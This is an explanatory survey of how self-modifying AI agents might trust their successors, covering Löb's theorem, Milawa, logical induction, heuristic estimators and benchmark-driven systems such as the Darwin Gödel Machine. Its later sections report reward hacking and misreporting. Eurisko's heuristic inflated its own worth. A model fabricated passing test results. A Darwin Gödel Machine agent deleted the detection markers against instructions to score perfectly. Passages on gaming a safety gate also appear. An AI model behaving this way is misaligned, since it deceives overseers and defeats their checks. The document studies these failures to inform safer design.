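Suppose every agent in the series must prove its actions safe for κ steps. When the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the incumbent may conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough because the incumbent made its own decision one step earlier. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way. The theory is consistent whatever whole number κ stands for, so an outsider can see that the series is safe for any finite number of steps. Inside the theory, however, every proof must allow for the case κ = 0, in which the axiom provides no basis for trusting a successor's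 proofs, and it's unclear what an agent should believe about κ.

*Model polymorphism* replaces the unknown number with an unknown level in a hierarchy of models, which are mathematical universes where the axioms hold. Each level contains the ones below it. An agent has to prove that its action is good at every level, and it can then treat its successor's theorems as true one level down. Statements about concrete matters, such as what a program will output, mean the same thing at every level, so moving down a level loses nothing relevant to the robot's goals.

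In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They derived "if φ has a proof, then φ" for HOL4's own logic by also assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the trusted proofs cannot use the extra assumption. They then showed how an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions would support model polymorphism. They produced a tool for proofs about self-replacing systems but did not build such a system.

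### Changing the logic

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, adds the notion of assertibility to the formal system. A statement is *assertible* if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no axiom for the reverse inference. It also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and no contradiction follows.

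The designers then add a rule outside the logic: if A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This solves a smaller version of the problem. Suppose the robot has an assistant that only proves theorems, and the assistant reports a proof that aisle 7 is safe to enter. The rule lets the robot act on that report. Otherwise it would have to go through the proof line by line, even if it knew that the assistant never makes mistakes.

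A successor that acts for itself is harder to trust, because the robot has to approve all of its decisions in advance. Weaver's solution uses symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each standing for a number one larger than the next. The first agent must prove that reaching the goal is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), its successor must prove that it is assertible κ₂ times over, and so on. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, but every finite part of the series can exist, and that is enough for consistency. Weaver admits that the device is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. He also suggests a more limited arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

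In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) considers logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. If □φ means "the agent believes φ", the third fact in the derivation of Löb's theorem becomes *positive introspection*: whatever the agent believes, it believes that it believes. The most widely used logics include this principle and rule out contradictory beliefs, which makes them inconsistent if the agent can think about sentences like L. Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, so their agents do not always know what they believe. One of them instead requires that the agent believe φ only if its beliefs are compatible with its knowing φ.

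A proof gate can't drop □φ → □□φ, because it is a fact about proofs in arithmetic. Dropping it also isn't enough to make Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge consistent. He keeps the principles that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. A version of a paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960 shows that these two principles already lead to a contradiction. Let D be the sentence "the agent knows that D is false". If D were true, the agent would know that it is false, so it would be false. Therefore D is false, and since the logic proves this, the agent knows it. But then D is true. This argument doesn't apply to a logic of belief alone, which doesn't assume that beliefs are true. Ahrenbach does not apply his logics to the approval of successors.

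### A program that replaced its own proof checker

Despite this, Jared Davis built Milawa, a program that replaces its own proof checker with a much more powerful one, based on a proof. Milawa, described in his dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009), starts with a simple checker, A, whose proofs consist of very small steps. It uses A to check a proof that a more convenient checker, B, accepts only formulas that have a proof under A. It then installs B and uses it to check a similar proof about a checker C, and so on. The last checker in the series is a full theorem prover, which can search for proofs itself and justify a formula by calculation or by rewriting it into a simpler one.

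For example, suppose A proves sums by counting up one at a time, so its proof that 617 + 384 = 1,001 takes hundreds of lines. B does the addition directly and accepts the result in one line. The proof about B has to show that whenever B's addition gives an answer, a proof of that answer by counting exists, but nobody has to write the long proof out.

Before anyone had verified the final prover, Davis used it as an untrusted proposer of the proofs that would justify installing it. It found the proofs and wrote them in a form that A could check. They covered about 13,000 theorems and took up about 8 gigabytes.

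Milawa avoids Löb's theorem because of what it proves about B:

- The robot wanted to prove that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true.
- Milawa proves that if B accepts φ, then φ has a proof under A.

The second statement does not include the claim that φ is true, so it is not of the form □φ → φ. Moore, in *Milawa*, describes the guarantee as faithfulness to a trusted checker, meaning that for anything a later checker accepts, there is a proof the trusted checker could verify, "resource constraints aside". Users who trust A can therefore trust everything the later checkers accept, but they need a separate reason to trust A. Davis and Myreen provided one in 2015, in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*, by using HOL4 to verify Milawa's original core of 1,700 lines of Lisp. Together with an earlier verification of the software that runs Lisp programs, this showed that Milawa, down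 to its machine code, can never report a false statement as proved. If Milawa's logic is consistent, Milawa could not have proved this about itself.

The robot could adopt the same rule for its faster proof checker, so that the designers would let it install any checker that provably accepts nothing the old one would reject. The robot would then have proved only that accepting one of the extra 1,000 pairs is as safe as a decision the old checker would have made with more time, not that the pairs themselves are safe. Since the designers already relied on the old checker, they take on no new risk from false proofs.

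The rule does not test whether a new checker is useful, however, so a checker that rejects every proof would pass. Milawa's users can see that the later checkers are more convenient, but the robot would need a separate test of speed. The rule also excludes any checker with a new axiom that lets it prove more than A can, even if the axiom is true and valuable. And because the rule applies only to changes in how the robot checks proofs, it cannot justify replacing the exact planner with a neural network or revising the definition of a good route.

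### Whether the obstacle matters beyond proofs

Researchers disagree about whether the obstacle would affect an agent that does not require proof. Demski recounts Stuart Armstrong's point that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The derivation of Löb's theorem assumes "if φ has a proof, then φ" with certainty, and an agent that is only 99% confident in its own reasoning never asserts that with certainty. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors, but Demski and his co-authors sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

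Sceptics add that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, because self-referential cases rarely come up in practice. They think anyone who expects Löb's theorem to be more of an obstacle should explain why the existing tools would fail. Some designers accept a weaker guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, for example, settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which doesn't require any system to prove its own soundness.

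Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it on their own source code when they need very high confidence in a change. Others who take the obstacle seriously ask how anyone could make a billion changes to their own mind using ordinary judgement and still expect to keep the same values.

The procrastination paradox is a better argument that the problem extends beyond formal proofs. An agent that keeps putting off pressing a button needs only to trust its successor's reasoning, without using formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to get around the obstacle, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form. Probabilities alone therefore don't solve the problem, although logical induction, a later method of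 assigning probabilities to unproved statements, does achieve a kind of self-trust.

For methods that weigh informal arguments, it isn't clear what self-trust would mean. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that learns that a good argument for some conclusion exists, without seeing the argument. If the estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate immediately. The paper concludes that it is hard to investigate whether a rule like that is safe until someone has a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

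The sceptics seem right about most changes that present systems make. An agent can patch its planner without vouching for everything its successor will ever prove, and Milawa shows that even the proof checker can change if the designers keep the rule for changing it fixed. The obstacle matters most for an agent that is also allowed to rewrite that rule and must justify doing so from its own axioms.

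The button paradox also depends on the task having no deadline and no penalty for delay. A robot that loses a little utility each day the button stays unpressed has a reason to press it today, and a robot with a known last day of service cannot leave the job to a successor on that day.

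## Judging statements that have not been proved

Suppose the proposer offers the robot a new planner, and the robot has searched for an hour without finding a proof that the planner never crashes. A proof gate would reject the planner. An engineer might think a crash very unlikely, because the planner is built like fifty others that have never crashed. The code already determines whether the planner ever crashes, but she can still have a degree of belief about it and use that belief to decide whether to continue the search, run tests or accept the planner as it is. The robot needs a way to form such beliefs too.

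### Why probability theory gives no direct answer

Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why an agent with limited time can't be expected to meet this requirement. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The rule also requires certainty about whether the planner crashes on a particular list of shelves. Under probability theory, the robot may be uncertain about pallets, but not about what a program does when the robot knows both the code and the input.

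The robot could apply the rule only to implications it has already proved. It could then be uncertain about the digit, but would still not know how probable a 7 should be.

The usual defence of the rule is that a bookmaker could take unlimited money from anyone who breaks it. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit someone who gives it a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can take unlimited money from the agent.

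### A market in mathematical statements

They model the agent's beliefs as prices in a stock market:

- A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's probability for φ on that day.
- A *deductive process* is a slow program that publishes more theorems every day. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
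- A *trader* is a program that buys and sells shares each day. Its order can depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. The trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to write its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's cash and shares on day n have a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it.

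For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents on every share, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and "A or B" is a theorem, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

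Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate prices that meet the criterion. On day n, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the first n programs from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. It merges all the copies into one large trader, the firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm can lose at most $2 in total, but it makes unlimited profits if any efficient trader does.
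4. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds prices at which the firm's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The firm's gains over all days add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

Step 4 works only because orders are continuous. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would profit at every price. But a continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

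### Will the rewrite crash?

Suppose an efficient program generates one theorem a day, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches 1, even if the deductive process takes far longer than n days to prove φₙ. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

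The robot can therefore learn from its proposer's record. If the proposer quickly generates one planner a day and each provably never crashes, the probability the robot assigns to "today's planner will crash" approaches 0, even if the robot is far from being able to find the proofs. If the planners never crash but the axioms are too weak to prove it, the probability of "this planner will crash at some point" never falls to 0. But the probability on day n of "today's planner will crash within f(n) steps" still approaches 0, for any function f that a program can compute. A robot with 100,000 orders left needs only this weaker assurance.

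If one planner in a hundred crashes and no efficient method can tell which, the price of "this planner crashes" settles near 1 cent, just as the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 cents. The value-of-computation formula takes probabilities of this kind as inputs.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

A proof-based agent cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, because of Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can have a similar kind of trust in its own future prices. The *self-trust theorem* uses the following quantities:

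- φₙ is a statement that an efficient program generates for day n.
- f(n) is a day later than n, and a program can calculate it in time polynomial in f(n).
- pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1, and δₙ is a small positive number. Efficient programs calculate both.
- wₙ is 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it exceeds pₙ by at least δₙ. Between these points, wₙ rises steadily from 0 to 1.
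- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise.
- Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n.

The theorem states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × wₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[wₙ] − εₙ

for some errors εₙ that approach 0 as n grows. Roughly, if the robot supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it already considers φ at least 95% likely on that supposition.

Löb's theorem rules out a stronger kind of trust, one that is certain and has no exceptions. The self-trust theorem is about high probability and allows an error on any given day. It also needs the gradual threshold, because it would be false with a sharp one. Let φₙ be the statement "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If an agent supposes that this price will be 50 cents or more, it should give φₙ a probability of 0, but the sharp version would require at least 50%. The later price ends up so close to 50 cents that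 no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and a gradual threshold treats the two sides almost the same.

The theorem covers the same market on a later day, with more theorems and more computing time. A robot could use the theorem to defer to conclusions it will reach after more thought, but not to approve a successor that calculates its prices differently.

### What a gate could do with a price

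Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no figure for its running time, which depends on details they leave open, but step 4 alone is infeasible as written. If the firm trades in 100 statements at whole-cent prices, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of prices.

Even with a much faster version, the criterion would guarantee nothing about any single decision the gate makes, because its guarantees hold only in the long run. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If one could, it would also decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible. A logical inductor also remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so it could price "this planner never crashes" at 99 cents for every planner for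 the first million days and still meet the criterion.

A gate could still safely use prices to choose which candidates to try to prove first, as long as it accepts a candidate only after proving it. Accepting candidates on price alone would be much riskier, except where the robot can undo the change.

A proposer that repeats the same trick will eventually fail if some efficient trader can recognize the trick and bet against it. Nobody can say in advance how many bad candidates the gate will accept before then. A proposer can also exploit the gate's threshold. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate if the price of "this candidate is safe" is at least 95 cents. Each candidate contains a copy of the pricing program, uses it to calculate the price of that statement about itself, and behaves safely only if the price is below 95 cents. The gate then accepts a candidate only when it is unsafe.

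This is the self-referential candidate of Moser and colleagues, with a price instead of a verdict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach the threshold, here 95 cents, and that the share of these statements that are true keeps returning to about 95%. The prices are therefore accurate as probabilities, but every acceptance is a mistake.

A gradual threshold helps here too. Suppose the gate's chance of accepting rises steadily from 0 at 95 cents to 1 at 96 cents, and the candidate can't see the gate's random choice. If the candidates switch at 95.5 cents instead, their prices approach 95.5 cents. The gate accepts about half of them, whether the price is just above or just below 95.5 cents, and about 95.5% of those it accepts are safe. That rate may be good enough for a planner, but it is poor for changes to the gate itself.

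### Agents built on logical induction

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions, and researchers have tried to build agents that use such beliefs to judge their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for *updateless* agents, which choose in advance how to respond to every possible observation instead of revising their probabilities as observations arrive. According to the summary in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its initial probabilities are coherent and it is *logically omniscient*, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows.

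The second condition assumes away the robot's main difficulty. It also removes the main reason to accept a rewrite, since an omniscient agent has no use for a faster proof checker. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace omniscience with a condition on a logical inductor, and to let another of the theorem's assumptions fail by an amount whose average over time approaches zero. The error could still be large on any one occasion.

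Demski has since turned to the question of when one logical inductor should trust another, which the self-trust theorem leaves open. In *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of the mentoring programme MATS, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI.

*What comes with cheap math*, a 2026 progress report, describes work on the same question. Its author and Anson Berns adapted an existing account of when to defer to someone else's judgement, then looked for inductors that do or don't deserve trust by that standard. Language models did most of the mathematics and wrote proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The author had not read these proofs or the exact statements of the theorems. Questioning the models had several times revealed large gaps between their English descriptions and what Lean had verified,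 and the author expects that there are more. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one its users intended, so these results are best treated as conjectures for now.

### Presuming independence

A good argument for a statement would lead a logical inductor to raise the statement's probability only after it had evidence that arguments of that kind tend to give the right answer. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, look for a method that responds to the argument directly. They start from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. When mathematicians know nothing about how two events are related, they treat the events as independent and multiply their probabilities. If someone later points out a connection, they revise the estimate.

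Suppose the new planner reads three yes-or-no sensors, x, y and z, each of which is equally likely to show yes or no. It runs two checks and crashes if exactly one of them passes:

- Check 1 passes if at least one of x and y is yes, and x and z differ.
- Check 2 passes if at least one of y and z is yes, and x and z differ.

The numbers below match those of an example in the 2022 paper. The first estimate treats every intermediate result as independent:

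1. At least one of two sensors shows yes with probability 3/4, and x and z differ with probability 1/2. Each check therefore passes with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.
2. Exactly one check passes with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

This is wrong because both checks depend on whether x and z differ. If they are the same, both checks fail and the planner doesn't crash. If they differ, the planner crashes when exactly one of the two "at least one" conditions holds. If those conditions were independent, the probability that exactly one holds would be 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, or about 19%.

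There is another connection. If x and z differ, one of them is yes, so one of the conditions holds, and the other holds only if y is yes. The planner therefore crashes exactly when x and z differ and y is no, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With three sensors, the robot could have tried all eight combinations. There would be too many combinations to try with 300 sensors, but the robot could still multiply probabilities and look for connections.

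### Between proof and sampling

A program that uses this kind of reasoning is a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker returns nothing useful until it receives a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose six properties that an estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
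- If X ≥ 0 has a proof, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

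They know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could correct any error it predicted.

Estimating in this way also differs from testing on random inputs. Suppose the robot hits a shelf only if three safeguards fail at once, and each fails on one order in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the robot hits a shelf on one order in a billion. A replay of 1,000 orders would almost certainly show no collision, whether the rate were one in a billion or one in a million. But if all three safeguards rely on the same camera and always fail together, the rate is one in 1,000, a million times the first estimate. A single argument about the shared camera is enough to correct the estimate.

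A gate should not treat a heuristic estimate as a measure of its total risk. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that the estimate accounts for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed. For example, 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring whole numbers that are both prime, because one of any two neighbours is even. Until their method takes this into account, it gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs.

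A proposer could exploit this by choosing which arguments to submit. Suppose a rewrite has 100 separate effects of equal size on the robot's speed, half good and half bad. If the proposer submits proofs of 30 good effects and omits the rest, the estimate rises to +30, although the true total is 0. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually succeed, even against an ideal estimator. The gate would need to search for arguments of its own, or get them from someone with an interest in rejecting the candidate.

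The proposer could also try many designs and submit the one with the lowest estimated risk. That design's safeguards may well share a camera that the gate's estimate does not account for. But a gate can still use an estimate as a reason to reject a candidate or investigate it further, and the presumptions behind the estimate show where to look. In the example, the gate could require evidence that the three safeguards fail independently.

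### Estimates for neural networks

By mid-2026, ARC's main goal was to estimate how a neural network behaves from its weights, without relying on test runs. ARC calls such an estimate *mechanistic* if it is made without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. One of its researchers illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 out of 1,000 tested numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. In a mechanistic estimate, each untested number still has a 50% chance, so the overall estimate rises only from 50% to 50.000002%.

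ARC is cautious here because training has heavily optimized the network's weights to look good, and possibly to mislead its developers. Nothing has optimized the outside world in this way, so ARC accepts sampling for facts about the inputs. The robot could count how often pallets block aisle 7, but it would have to analyse the planner's weights to learn how the planner responds.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given type. For simple networks called multilayer perceptrons, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Starting from the input distribution, it calculates how the averages, the spread and more complex statistics change at each layer. But its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, and a trained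 planner's weights are not random.

Results for trained networks are more limited. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling* summarizes a report from ARC of progress on matching sampling for trained two-layer perceptrons. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

For a trained network, the estimator also needs an explanation of the structure that training has put into the weights. ARC's overview says that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. When ARC's executive director returned in 2026, *Returning to ARC* named techniques for finding such explanations as a main focus of the next six months.

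A proposer that controls the code could also hide the structure. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a proposer could scramble a network's weights this way, ARC's researcher expects that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. The robot's gate would then monitor the overnight training run and reject any network that arrives without such a record.

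ARC eventually wants to train networks until the estimated probability of a catastrophe is acceptably low. This would test the estimator severely, because training would search directly for networks with low estimates, including any whose estimates are wrongly low. ARC's more immediate aim is for its methods to do at least as well as sampling. Until they do so for networks like the robot's planner, a gate that can't find a proof has to judge the planner mainly by running it.

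## Accepting changes on test results

Programs that judge changes to themselves by results are older than the Gödel machine, and one of the first, Lenat's Eurisko, ran into a problem that still affects the approach. Its heuristics could inspect and rewrite other heuristics, and each had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. By Lenat's account, one new heuristic discovered nothing but quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually put a small part of the program, an early trusted core, out of their reach.

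The self-modifying programs that Schmidhuber and his colleagues built in the 1990s used the *success-story algorithm*. It keeps a list of the modifications still in force and when each was made. At certain checkpoints, it calculates the average reward per hour since the program started and since each modification. These averages have to rise from the oldest starting point to the newest. If they don't, the program undoes its latest modification and checks again.

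Suppose the robot completes 10 orders an hour for its first 1,000 hours. It then makes change A and completes 12 an hour for 500 hours, makes change B, and completes 11 an hour for another 500. It has averaged 10.75 orders an hour since the start, 11.5 since A and 11 since B. The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the robot undoes B and keeps A.

The algorithm needs no proof and no separate test, but it can't identify what caused an improvement. If customers had started placing simpler orders at hour 1,000, it would attribute the improvement to A. The robot also has to adopt each change before evaluating it. Current systems avoid both problems by testing candidate changes on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that they can repeat under the same conditions.

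### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proof with scores on coding benchmarks. The system revises a coding agent made up of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and working procedure. It does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files.

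They used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent repairs reported faults in real Python projects, and hidden tests check the repairs. Polyglot has programming tasks in several languages. The system ran for 80 iterations on each benchmark, producing one new agent per iteration:

1. It picks a parent from an *archive* of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
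3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

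w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks but already has nine working children gets about the same weight as a childless agent that solves 20%. The system therefore prefers good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

The test for entering the archive is very permissive, since a child agent can enter even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent. Scores matter later, when the system chooses which agents to build on and which one to return at the end. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and ended that line.

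Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always revises the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every revision | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always revises the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference, though the comparison is not quite even. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each.

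The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. More likely, the search favoured agents that happened to do well on those tasks.

Some improvements carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The best Polyglot agent scored only about one percentage point higher than the first agent with either of two other models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result is weak evidence.

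### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine revised a scaffold to address a known fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result without running the command. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect these inventions, the scaffold recorded markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the evaluator flagged an imitated tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, in a line whose changes included deleting invented results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications, having removed the code that recorded the markers despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the evaluator could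 not detect invented results, and the model could go on producing them.

The evaluator's code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. An agent could still cheat with the code hidden because the evaluator relied on records that the agent's own code produced. Eurisko had the same weakness. If the sandbox had recorded the tool calls instead, the agent could not have gained points this way.

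In the main experiments, the agents could not edit the benchmark, the archive's rules or the formula for choosing parents. Some later systems relax these limits. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, although the full Polyglot test still follows the reviewer's verdict. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, in which the agent can also edit the procedure for making modifications. *Hyperagents* (2026) claims, based on an inspection of the code changes, that this system improves "its own ability to improve". If an agent can change how it is judged, a rising score from its own reviewer may only mean that the reviewer has become more lenient, so there has to be some test that the agent cannot change.

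### Scoring a program by its descendants

The Darwin machine is based on the assumption that an agent which solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support for this. It compared the scores used by the Darwin machine and a similar system, SICA, with how well each agent's descendants later performed. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

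A change that improves an agent's current score can make later revisions harder. An agent might solve more tasks after adding a long list of special cases to its code, but its children would then have to work around them. Conversely, a better editing tool might do little for the agent's current score but make every later revision easier.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests passed by the whole clade:

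score(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests attempted by a and its descendants

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 12 of 60 each. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but its two children pass 33 each. A's clade has passed 54 of 180 tests, or 30%, and B's has passed 90 of 180, or 50%. The Huxley machine would usually build on B, whereas the Darwin machine would favour A.

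The machine chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent from a range of plausible values around its clade's score, then revises the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide when the clade has attempted few tests, so little-tested agents can still be chosen. After every test, the machine decides whether to test again or create a new agent, whereas the Darwin machine completes a whole batch of tests even if a child fails the first nine.

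The clade score correlated with later success on the two benchmarks at 0.78 and 0.63. On SWE-bench, the Huxley machine's best agent scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems. Its lead over the runner-up was only two of the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine also used 2.38 times less computing time, which is a better argument for it than the score. The evaluator and the model's weights again stayed fixed.

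Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to the true expected quality of an agent's best descendant could make the same decisions as the Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every modification uses one unit of it. A warehouse robot meets none of these conditions. It receives reward throughout its life, and the original Gödel machine design was difficult largely because proofs take so much computation.

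### Whether a failure guides the next edit

The Darwin machine shows o1 a failed task so that the next edit addresses a real weakness. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the system's public logs to test whether the edits fixed the failures that prompted them.

The system had chosen these failures at random, so the logs contain a randomized experiment. Suppose a parent fails 30 tasks and its child solves three of them. If it makes no difference which failure o1 saw, the failure shown has a 1 in 10 chance of being one of the three. Adding up these chances over 145 usable edits gives 16.4 expected repairs of the failure shown, but there were 12. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points.

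The feedback may still have been useful. The system asked for general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures would help the other tasks as much as the one shown. But the average edit achieved little. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

He then simulated the SWE-bench run using the system's own selection rules and edits that were sometimes good and sometimes bad but had no effect on average. The best score in a simulated run was typically 51%, compared with 50% for the real system. Without the archive, the simulation reached 24% and the real system 23%. The simulation takes its spread and noise from the same real runs, so the match shows only that selection among undirected edits could have produced the whole gain. If it did, nearly all the progress came from testing, and the quality of the result depends on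 the tests.

Judging by the logs, self-editing may instead have beaten a fixed editor because the fixed editor did worse as the agents it edited became less like it. He found no sign that better agents made better edits. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. The fixed editor's rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second.

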